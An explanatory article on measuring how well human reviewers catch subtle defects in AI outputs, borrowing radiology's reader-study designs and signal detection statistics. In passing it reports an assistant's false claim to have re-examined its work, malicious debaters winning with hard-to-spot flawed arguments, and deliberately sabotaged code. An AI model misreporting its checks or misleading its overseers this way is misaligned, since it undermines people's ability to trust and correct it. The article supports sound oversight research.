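# Measuring how reliably people detect subtle defects in AI outputs

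## What is measured, and why the method comes from radiology

Programmers review code written by AI agents, lawyers read contracts drafted by AI, and paid raters compare chatbot answers. To measure how well such reviewers detect faults, a researcher gives them AI outputs (answers, programs or documents) whose faults the researcher already knows, then counts the faults they find and the objections they make without cause. The most developed method for this is the multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, which comes from diagnostic radiology, where it is used to measure how reliably doctors find disease in images.

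A defect is a fault that the owner of the task would want corrected. The troublesome defects are subtle, meaning that the output looks sound and no automatic check or visible failure reveals the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted a subtle defect in a billing program. An AI coding agent had to total a member's charges by adding the approved ones, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancellations. The agent's version skipped refunds as if they were cancellations. The program ran and passed its automatic checks, but a member who paid $50 and got it back would still show a total of $50. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose the fault, but testing one charge against an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

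AI systems also make such mistakes without experimenters causing them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 confirmed silent failures from 1,030 recorded runs in which AI agents repaired code. That is about one run in six, but the tasks came from two security-focused datasets, and the rate in ordinary programming may be quite different. Passing tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because developers rarely write the tests before prompting an AI tool, according to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026). The tests therefore tend to come with the code, and an agent that has misunderstood the refund rule can easily write tests that contain the same mistake.

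Detecting defects matters at two points in an AI system's life, and the first is training. Human judges rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings as a signal of what the model should do more of. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists reasons why these judgements may be systematically wrong, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, which mostly average out over thousands of ratings. If raters regularly approve programs that skip refunds, training rewards the model for writing them.

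The other point is just before use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems. But *The End of Code Review* (2026) says that most organisations first respond to AI coding tools by letting an agent write the code and a human review it, and that this gives no real assurance. It argues partly that reviewers cannot keep pace with agents. The rest of its case is a claim about how often reviewers catch defects, and testing that claim requires measuring the rate.

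### Four outcomes, and why percent correct misleads

A review that ends in a yes-or-no verdict has four possible outcomes. If the output is defective, the reviewer either flags it (a hit) or passes it (a miss). If the output is clean, meaning it has no defect that matters, the reviewer either flags it (a false alarm) or passes it (a correct rejection). The detection rate is the share of defective outputs that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs they flag. Medical papers call the detection rate sensitivity, and they usually report specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) instead of the false-alarm rate.

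The obvious single score, the percentage of correct verdicts, is a bad one when defects are rare. Take 100 outputs, 5 of them defective, and three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Defective outputs flagged (of 5) | Clean outputs flagged (of 95) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Flags everything | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Reads carefully | 4 | 10 | 89 |

When 5% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who flags nothing, without even opening the files, is 95% correct, six points better than a careful reviewer. Accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are defective. On a test set that is half defective, the reviewer who flags nothing scores 50% and the careful one about 85%, although neither has changed how they work.

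The detection rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who flags every output scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests for people who use AI, states that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting a false alarm whenever the candidate "corrects" one. A study therefore needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Statistics such as d′ and AUC use both rates to measure how well a reviewer tells defective outputs from clean ones.

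"Hit" and "false alarm" can mean different things in different studies, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person's initial decision disagrees with an AI recommendation. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. A study of defect detection would count accepting wrong advice as a miss.

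### The reader study

Radiology ran into this problem with scanners. A person has to read a scanner's images, so nobody can judge the scanner apart from its readers. Readers differ in skill and in how readily they call something suspicious. Cases also differ in difficulty, since a large tumour in clear tissue is easier to find than a faint one in dense tissue. Suppose a hospital's best radiologist finds 90% of tumours with a new scanner, while a colleague found 75% with the old one. The improvement could come from the scanner, the radiologist or a run of easy patients, and nobody can tell which from these data.

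The multi-reader multi-case study avoids this problem by having several people read many of the same cases. *G4 & the balanced metric family* (Marra, 2024) outlines the method. Researchers gather cases that represent the patients for whom the device is meant. For each case, they establish a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether the disease is present, such as a biopsy or, commonly, the judgment of a panel of experts separate from the readers. The readers judge the cases under each imaging method, and the researchers score every reader against the reference standard and compare the average scores for the two methods. In the fully crossed version, every reader reads every case under every method. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends this version because it yields balanced data and more statistical power. It also removes the confusion in the hospital example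 above, because both methods are tested with the same readers and the same patients.

These studies use few radiologists and many cases. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, puts the usual size at 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and 25 to 100 nondiseased cases. Six radiologists who read 120 cases under two methods produce 1,440 readings. For each reading, the radiologist typically rates their confidence that disease is present, which provides more information than a yes or no.

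Such a set of cases contains far more disease than a clinic sees. Marra notes that the prevalence of a disease, the share of people who have it, is often below 10%. At 5%, a study would need 1,000 patients to obtain 50 diseased ones, so enriching the set saves a great deal of reading. The arithmetic permits it: the detection rate uses only the diseased cases and the false-alarm rate only the healthy ones, so neither depends on the mix in the way that percent correct does. (Whether people look just as hard when disease is rare is a question about behaviour, and the arithmetic cannot answer it.)

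The design also has its own analysis, which treats the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. A hospital considering the scanner needs this because it wants to know how the scanner will perform with its own radiologists and patients, rather than with the six radiologists and 120 patients in the study. The uncertainty around the result therefore includes the chance variation from sampling both readers and cases. In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette published one of the two commonly used methods. Hillis gives an example of a question the analysis can answer, whether scans at a slightly lower radiation dose are as good as scans at the usual dose. A company that wants to cut review time from twenty minutes to ten has the same kind of question.

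### From scans to AI outputs

The parts of a reader study carry over to AI review as follows, with the billing program as the example.

| Imaging | AI review | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reviewer | A programmer who checks the agent's code |
| Case | Output | The function that totals a member's charges |
| Lesion | Defect | Refunds skipped instead of subtracted |
| Imaging method | Review condition: the time, tools and help available | Ten minutes, with a panel for running the code |
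| Biopsy | Reference standard | A charge and an equal refund, which must total zero |

The comparison with radiology is weakest when it comes to locating the defect. A radiologist can point to a tumour in an image, but a bad step in a long argument may have no clear location. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of AI answers with annotated errors, reports that the location of an error can remain ambiguous even to someone who has both the correct answer and the flawed one. A study therefore needs a rule for what counts as a hit. For example, a reviewer who flags a defective billing function because its variable names are confusing has flagged a defective output without finding the defect.

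One output can also contain several defects. A reviewer may reject a report over a wrong date but miss an invented source two pages later. The reviewer would get full credit if scored by output but only half if scored by defect.

Some defects are omissions, which leave nothing on the page to see. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, draws on research into automation in critical domains, where people were less likely to notice problems that the automated system had failed to address. His examples for code are a missing handler and a missing test. To catch these, a reviewer has to know what the output should contain, which they can't learn by reading it closely.

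The reference standard is also less certain. A biopsy settles most questions about a tumour, but for many AI outputs somebody has to decide what counts as a fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, want to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and they point out that researchers must then choose a standard of fairness before there is anything to detect. Another difference helps the reviewer. A radiologist in a reader study judges finished images, but someone checking a program can run it on new inputs or question the AI that wrote it. What reviewers see depends partly on what they think to try, so the description of a review condition has to include their tools.

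### Scalable oversight

All of this assumes that somebody can establish the truth about each output, which becomes difficult when the AI system knows more about the task than the people checking it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. AISI describes these methods as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For instance, another AI model may assist the rater, or strong models may debate each other while the rater judges the outcome.

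Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a way to study such methods before AI systems broadly exceed human abilities. The experimenter chooses tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The specialists can then provide the correct answers for scoring everyone else. In a first trial, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and QuALITY, a timed reading-comprehension test. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. Both tasks were scored on the person's final answer, so the results do not directly measure how often people caught the assistant's errors. A reader study could measure this by including an oversight method as a review condition and comparing it with plain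 review of the same outputs.

Much of this is still open, and AISI's agenda treats systematic human error as a research problem of its own. AISI asks whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that slower raters produce less training data. According to the agenda, a rater with good judgement would decide quickly on very easy choices and also on very hard ones, where extra time helps little. AISI asks whether people do this with AI outputs. It also asks whether questioning the strong model helps people tell if its answers are accurate, and whether raters ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically. The agenda assumes throughout, as a reference standard does, that each output has a quality somebody could in theory know, even if it is not immediately apparent.

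AISI also calls for running oversight protocols with human participants, including small trials run only to improve the experimental design. Its reason is that in earlier OpenAI experiments on debate, studies with people showed that malicious debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

### How much of the method has crossed over

Research on AI review has adopted parts of the imaging method. The best established part is the use of material whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* offers errors that domain experts have validated, and Dissanayake and colleagues used both seeded defects (faults that the experimenters inserted on purpose) and correct programs. The scoring method has mainly been proposed rather than used. Langer and colleagues argue for a framework for future studies that separates people's sensitivity to errors from their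 tendency to report them. *Beyond AI advice* calculates both rates from people's behaviour, but for taking advice rather than inspecting finished work.

No study of people checking language-model output appears to have used radiology's method of having several reviewers judge many of the same cases and then testing whether the result would hold for other reviewers and other cases. Dissanayake and colleagues show why this matters. Each of their 36 programmers was given two of the study's six silent defects, and the share of programmers who fixed a given defect ranged from 8% to 75%. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for the correct programs. Its statistical models account for differences among the six tasks but don't treat them as a sample of all the tasks an agent might get wrong, and the researchers say that their aggregate findings are specific to the defects sampled. Because the fix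 rates varied so widely, six other defects could well have produced an average very different from the study's 39%. Recruiting a hundred more programmers would barely reduce that uncertainty, since it comes from having only six defects. The imaging studies that Hillis describes instead use a handful of readers and 50 to 200 cases.

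## Building a test set of outputs with known defects

A study of how well people detect defects in AI outputs needs dozens of outputs, some clean and some defective, and the researchers must know which are which before any reviewer sees them. Mistakes in this labeling carry through to the measured detection and false-alarm rates.

### Assembling the set

Suppose a company wants to know how well its programmers check the billing code that its AI agent writes. The researchers first sample programs that the agent wrote for real requests, keeping each request and anything else a reviewer would normally have. They should draw the sample before looking at the programs' quality, since hand-picking tidy programs would make checking look easier than it is.

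Next they establish which programs are clean, by running each one on inputs that the agent's own tests left out and by having experts compare it with the request. The test set needs clean programs to measure how often reviewers reject correct work. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted 65 defects in the software tools of a group of AI agents that analyse astronomical data. Of these, 47 got past the automatic checks, and an AI code reviewer then stopped all but one. However, the same reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes.

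The researchers then obtain defective outputs and record each defect's location, its consequence, and what a reviewer would need to find it. For the skipped refunds, the record would give the lines that handle refunds, the $50 total that should be zero, and the instruction to subtract refunds. The instruction belongs in the record because reviewers can't spot a conflict with a requirement they have never seen. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used such conflicts as a control. In each software design document, a seeding agent removed three decisions, added three defects visible in the document, and added three conflicts with requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation. Low detection of these conflicts by reviewers who lacked the conversation only confirmed that the set-up had worked.

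### Where the defects come from

| Source of the defect | How the researchers know it is there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert seeds it | The expert put it there | Slow and expensive, and limited to what experts think of |
| A model seeds it and people or tests verify it | A test fails, or an expert confirms the fault | Tends to be a small, local change |
| The AI system made it and somebody found it later | A bug report, a repair or a failed test | Defects that nobody found never enter the set |

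Natural defects are the most realistic, but they can be rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model draft short financial briefs from company filings and planned to compare how often an AI reviewer caught seeded and natural errors. The drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs, so the comparison was impossible. With seeding, researchers can create as many defects as a study needs and record where each one is.

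Using a model to insert defects takes little effort, but somebody has to check the results. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers asked GPT-4 to corrupt expert solutions to mathematics and science problems. They started with 187 solutions and kept 95 after reviewing them by hand. Some of the originals contained mistakes or too little detail to verify, and in other cases GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the correct answer by accident.

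### Grading subtlety

The last step before any reviewer sees the set is to grade how subtle each defect is. Researchers can run automatic checks and set aside any defects the checks catch, which in Zhou's case would leave 47 of 65. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs injected into machine-learning code, similarly labels a bug "silent" if it worsens the program's score on the final test data without changing its score on the validation data, which a developer would normally watch.

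Whether a defect looks sound is a matter of judgement. *BuggyMLE* rates its bugs for realism from 1 to 5. A bug at level 1 is overt sabotage with a made-up comment to justify it, and bugs at levels 4 and 5 closely resemble honest mistakes. A realistic bug isn't necessarily subtle, though, because many honest mistakes are easy to notice. To rate subtlety, experts would instead estimate how likely a competent reviewer is to miss the defect with the time and tools that the study allows.

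Researchers have to grade the subtlety of defects before the study because grading by results is circular. If they call a defect subtle because the reviewers in the study missed it, they will find that reviewers miss subtle defects. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a benchmark of hardware-design code, has a "hard" subset of the 22 designs on which at least half of the twelve AI reviewers went wrong. Mahmud sensibly offers this subset as a target for future models rather than as a fair estimate of how well those twelve perform.

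### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* is the most thoroughly documented collection of this kind. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. One of its datasets also includes law questions. The collection uses all the sources of defects described above.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the flaws came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
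| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 altered expert solutions | The researchers, by hand |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers | Natural | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to each question | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |
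| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 hard science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 drafts, most of which experts revised | 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, half with a defective solution | GPT-4 inserted a bug | The original test cases and two programmers |

The science questions come closest to deliberate, expert-made subtlety. The instructions asked the experts for errors that could fool a non-expert with time to search the internet and a calculator to hand. Each flawed solution also needed one clear first error that other experts would agree on. The experts modified 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 as they stood. (OpenAI had earlier used a similar approach for code, paying contractors to insert subtle bugs.)

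*FindTheFlaws* also provides a rare measurement of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of people judging natural AI errors. The clinicians could look things up online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On the 222 questions that the researchers considered reliable, clinicians in the single-clinician baseline identified 44% of the flawed answers as flawed and wrongly rejected 8% of the correct ones. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by choosing questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and most clinicians did not know this while working through the first half.

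Programmers did far better on Python650, recognising 98% of the defective programs in the human baseline. The researchers had chosen those programs because GPT-4 missed the bug, so whether one model misses a bug is evidently a poor predictor of whether people will.

Recognising that an answer is flawed is also easier than saying what is wrong with it. For the medical answers, the baseline clinician named the same problem as the reference expert in only 34% of the flawed cases tested. Programmers matched the reference 26% of the time on a harder task, where explanations reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Some of these mismatches are probably not the reviewers' fault, because experts can describe one error in different ways or object to different errors in the same answer. The Claude model that decided whether two descriptions matched may also have made mistakes.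 *FindTheFlaws* suggests that the low agreement on the harder task may reflect real ambiguity.

The first round of testing used five AI models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost all of them did better than the individual clinician at both judging the medical answers and naming the errors, but the Lojban expert did much better than every model. GPT-4o judged the science solutions about as well as the other leading models but was worse at identifying the error. The version published in 2026 added newer models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Much stronger models exist now, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest.

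### Breaking correct code in a classroom

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that automatically seeded defects in programs for an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. A student describes a task in words, GPT-4o-mini writes the program, and the platform runs it against hidden tests. If the program fails, the student gets it unchanged, and the researchers count its fault as a natural bug. If it passes, the platform instructs the same model to inject a realistic bug, and the model produces five candidate versions. The student gets the first version that compiles but fails the tests. If none does, the student gets the correct program, which happened in about 7% of turns.

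The injected bugs were small. One made a counter go up by two instead of one, and another started a loop one position beyond the end of a list. The data cover 917 students and 2,636 sessions, where a session is one student's work on one of five tasks. The students responded quite differently to the two sources of bugs when a session's first program was faulty:

| First response to a faulty program | Natural bug | Injected bug |
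|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote a new prompt | 52% | 31% |
| Solved the problem with that response | 51% | 90% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

Pădurean and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from these results that injection itself makes bugs easier. The platform injected a bug only after the assistant had written a correct program, so the student had already described the task well enough. A natural bug often came from an incomplete or mistaken description, so fixing it took more than changing a few characters. The preference for editing injected bugs was also clear in only two of the five tasks.

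The study measured how students repair code they know to be broken, so none of these percentages is a detection rate. The platform told students that the program had failed and showed them the failing test, and the course had warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes. The same setup could support a detection study if the researchers hid the test results, showed students many more correct programs, and asked them whether each program was right before revealing anything. The researchers would also need to choose bugs that ordinary tests do not expose.

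### Do seeded defects resemble natural ones?

The four-character edits illustrate a general worry that seeded defects may be too isolated. A model asked to break a working program will usually change one thing and leave the rest intact. When a model gets the task itself wrong, the error may run through the whole program, so that every line looks consistent with the others.

Mahmud provides the cleanest comparison of real and artificial bugs. For each of 42 designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, the benchmark has one bug that an AI code generator really made and one artificial bug, such as a swapped operator. Twelve AI models, and no people, reviewed the designs, making 504 judgements on each set of bugs. They missed the real bug in 28 judgements (5.6%) and the artificial bug in 9 (1.8%), and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than artificial ones. The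 false-alarm rate on the correct versions was nearly the same, at 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that artificial bugs are easier to detect because they change a single visible symbol, whereas AI-written bugs sit in code that a model generated to look right. However, the judgements cover only 42 designs, so a few unusually hard ones could account for much of the difference.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Lijo cites it for the claim that seeding can overstate detection. Five AI models reviewed 100 artificial bugs and 50 real code changes from open-source projects. Each model received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a reviewer's findings that are right with the share of known defects it finds. The best model scored 0.847 on the artificial bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

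This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeding, because the real changes were much longer than the artificial ones (a median of 117 lines against 5) and also contained formatting changes and unrelated edits. Kumar and colleagues identify length as the strongest predictor of the score. The labels are also a problem, because the real items were merged bug fixes, and a script marked the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of the bug. If the models were shown the fixes as merged, a model that found nothing wrong with successfully repaired code would have lost points. Mahmud's result is better evidence that real bugs are harder to catch, because the design was held constant, and it puts the difference at a factor of about three rather than thirteen.

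No comparable test with people appears to exist. People might show a bigger difference than the models did, since a single odd symbol may stand out to a reader who would accept a fluent but mistaken program. Or they might show a smaller one, because they tire and skim, and can overlook a one-character change that a model would process.

A researcher could also raise or lower the average detection rate considerably just by changing the mix of planted defects. Lijo planted five types of wrong figure in the financial briefs. In one type, the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, so the same number appeared twice, and the AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors. For the other types, such as transposed digits or a figure from an earlier period, it caught between 44% and 67%.

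For now, a detection rate on seeded defects is safer for comparing review conditions than for predicting how many defects reviewers will catch at work. Even a comparison can mislead if one condition helps mainly with seeded defects, as a tool that highlights odd symbols might. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* added a separate set of natural defects alongside its seeded ones, and a study of human reviewers could do the same.

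### When the reference standard is wrong

So far we have treated the labels "clean" and "defective" as correct, but the tests and experts that produce them also miss defects. Suppose 10 of the 100 outputs labeled clean in a test set contain defects that nobody has noticed. A perfect reviewer flags only those 10 of the 100 and gets a measured false-alarm rate of 10%, even though every flag was correct. A weaker reviewer who misses all 10 and flags none of the others gets a rate of zero and looks better than the perfect one.

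The detection rate also becomes less accurate. Say the set also contains 50 known defects, and both reviewers find all of them. Both score 100%, but the weaker reviewer actually found 50 of 60 defects, or 83%. The mislabelled outputs are likely to hold the subtlest defects in the set, because whoever built the set missed them. The labelling errors therefore hurt the best reviewers most.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured how much wrong labels can inflate the false-alarm rate. Six AI models reviewed short Python and Java programs from well-known benchmarks. Farrag first audited the labels by running the programs against the strongest public tests available, which left 424 programs labeled correct. Later checks found defects in 79 of these. When the models gave only a verdict, correcting the labels lowered their false-alarm rate from 10.6%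 to 3.7%, so most of the apparent false alarms had been correct flags.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is about what counts as a defect. In 29 of the programs that Farrag reclassified, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as when a number grew too large for the computer to store in the usual way. If those programs count as correct, the false-alarm rate is 5.0%. Whether such a fault matters in a billing program, for example, depends on how large the bills get.

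In the opposite error, an output labeled defective is actually clean, and a reviewer who correctly passes it is scored as missing a defect. Mahmud found six such items among 120 designs. Their code was logically correct but failed its tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six designs accounted for 59 of the twelve models' 118 apparent misses. Before Mahmud removed them, most of the models seemed to have a blind spot for bugs from one code generator.

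Collections of natural defects are also incomplete, because they include only the defects people have found so far. *PROBE* (2026) gathers 2,457 bugs from 20 open-source software projects and estimates that maintainers would fix 5,200 within five years and 9,400 within ten. If a perfect bug finder reported all of these, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the list, and the rest would be wrongly counted as false alarms.

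Running the output is the most direct remedy where possible, but a test covers only the inputs somebody thought of, and the test itself can be broken. One benchmark that Farrag re-examined had test code that defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 defective ones. A formal check proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Mahmud's labels rest on simulation, and the paper acknowledges that a formal check would cover inputs that the simulations do not. Even a proof depends on the specification being right. *FindTheFlaws* could use a parser to confirm that a Lojban sentence was grammatical, but one of its two experts still disputed the official answers to 18 questions because Lojban speakers disagree about one of the rules.

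Most AI outputs are neither programs nor Lojban, so researchers have to rely on panels of experts. The difficulty is what to do when the experts disagree. *FindTheFlaws* set aside 97 of its 319 medical questions because neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The key may have been wrong, or the questions may simply have been very hard. In CELS, the researchers excluded a sentence if only one expert objected to it, which removed 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18%. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but a fault that one expert sees and another misses is exactly what a subtle defect looks like. Strict agreement rules therefore tend to leave an easier test set. A third expert could settle some of these cases, as a computer science lecturer did for 32 disputed programs in Python650, at a cost that grows with the difficulty of the material. (Agreement is no help at all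 where the task is beyond every expert on the panel.)

It takes less work to use the reviewers' own answers to decide which labels to recheck. In Mahmud's benchmark, there was only one design on which all twelve models failed, and the problem turned out to be a mismatch between its specification and the reference code. Farrag re-examined all 135 programs labeled correct that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 were ambiguous, and most of the rest had no defect that Farrag could find.

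But re-examining only the flagged items introduces a bias. It can turn false alarms into hits, while a defect that every reviewer missed stays labeled "clean" and is never counted as a miss. For this reason, Farrag, whose search had concentrated on rejected programs, kept the audited labels for the main analysis and used the corrected ones to check the result. A study with people should also re-examine a random sample of the outputs that nobody flagged, and the experts re-examining outputs should not know which ones the reviewers flagged. Two independent checks are better than one because checkers may reject different labels. In *PROBE*, an AI agent and a person independently checked 100 of the bug labels. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, but both rejected only 6 of the same labels.

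Overlap of this kind can also be used to estimate how many defects both checkers missed, as Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. Suppose one expert finds 20 defects in the supposedly clean outputs, another finds 15, and 12 are the same. The first expert found 12 of the second's 15, a detection rate of about 80%, so the first expert's 20 are probably about 80% of a total of 25. Together they found 23, which leaves about 2 undiscovered. This assumes the experts' chances of finding a defect are independent. With subtle defects they probably aren't, because a defect that is hard for one expert to find tends to be hard for the other, in which case the estimate is too low.

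## Scoring what reviewers say

Once reviewers have judged the test set, each has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and one reviewer can do better than another on the first rate but worse on the second. Suppose one programmer flags 84% of the defective billing programs and 16% of the clean ones, while a colleague flags 50% and 2.3%. The first programmer finds more defects, but perhaps only because they object more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates a reviewer's ability from their readiness to object, and by its measure these two programmers are equally able.

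### Two overlapping curves

The theory assumes that a reviewer feels some amount of suspicion after reading an output. Defective outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but a clumsy program that works can look worse than a tidy one that skips refunds. The usual model represents suspicion of clean and defective outputs as two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags every output above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe people who monitor AI systems as accumulating evidence until it justifies stepping in.

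We measure suspicion in standard deviations of either curve, with zero midway between the two peaks. If the peaks are d′ apart, the clean curve peaks at −d′/2 and the defective curve at +d′/2. For a criterion at c, the detection rate H is the share of the area under the defective curve that lies above c, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the area under the clean curve that lies above c.

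To recover d′ and c from the two rates, we need the inverse normal function z, which turns a share into a position. z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying it to both rates gives

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding them removes d′:

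d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell defective outputs from clean ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag defects, and a negative c means they flag them readily. The first programmer has z(H) = 1 and z(F) = −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. The colleague has z(H) = 0 and z(F) = −2, so d′ is again 2 but c is 1. By percent correct, the first programmer would rank higher on a set that is half defective (84% against 74%) but lower on one that is 5% defective (84% against 95%).

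The formulas don't work when a reviewer finds every defect or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often in small studies. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for tests of checking, adds one half to the number of outputs flagged and one to the total, separately for defective and clean outputs. A reviewer who flags all 10 defective outputs gets a detection rate of 10.5/11, or 95%.

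The correction makes the highest possible score depend on the size of the test. A flawless reviewer gets a d′ of 3.4 on ten defective and ten clean outputs, and 4.7 on fifty of each. The correction also distorts scores when the two groups are very unequal in size. With 5 defective outputs and 95 clean ones, a reviewer who flags nothing has corrected rates of 0.5/6 and 0.5/96, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 even though the reviewer treated every output the same. Using similar numbers of defective and clean outputs avoids this distortion.

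### More suspicious or less able?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily percent correct can lead to the wrong diagnosis. The reviewers were five AI models rather than people. They checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as one for a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or broke exactly one, and the reviewers were always shown the customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied only the labelling of the evidence and the length of the assistant's account of its own checking.

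The longest account included a claim to have re-examined the criterion at issue, which was false whenever the recommendation was defective. When the customer reviews did not say which restaurant they were about, the results were:

| Account of the checking | Correct verdicts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
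| One step per criterion | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus the claim to have re-examined | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With longer accounts, the models missed no more errors but rejected more correct recommendations, so the whole loss of accuracy came from a change in their criterion, the threshold for rejecting a recommendation. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the longer accounts fooled the models. The distinction matters because a reviewer who is too suspicious needs a different threshold, while one who can't see the difference needs better tools or more knowledge. Labelling each customer review with its restaurant reduced false alarms in all five models, in the worst case from 96% to 65%. Even with the labels, longer accounts made three of the models more likely to reject recommendations, but the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, changed little.

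The evidence that ability stayed the same is weaker than the table suggests, because the task was so easy. With the longest account, the models caught all of the roughly 285 defective recommendations. The d′ of 2.68 is therefore the highest value that the correction allows for that many judgements at that false-alarm rate, and a modest loss of ability could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not extend to concealed errors, which matter most here.

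People's criteria can also shift while their accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people working alone (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design), but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ and about the same c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their study is weak evidence for this because it tested lay people on a word task.

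### Ratings, the ROC curve and AUC

A yes-or-no verdict gives one pair of rates, at whatever criterion the reviewer happened to adopt. A rating gives several. Suppose a reviewer rates six billing programs from 1 (surely fine) to 5 (surely defective). The three defective programs get 5, 4 and 2, and the three clean ones get 3, 2 and 1. The researcher can now choose any rating as the cut-off for a flag:

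| Ratings counted as a flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 and above | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 and above | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 and above | 1 | 2/3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off. A scale with five ratings gives four points on the curve, plus the two corners where the reviewer flags nothing or everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of defective from sound outputs.

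Comparing pairs gives the same number, because AUC is the chance that a random defective output gets a higher rating than a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. Three defective and three clean programs make nine pairs. The defective programs rated 5 and 4 are each rated higher than all three clean ones. The defective program rated 2 is below the clean program rated 3, tied with the one rated 2 and above the one rated 1. That makes 3 + 3 + 1½ = 7½ out of 9, an AUC of 0.83.

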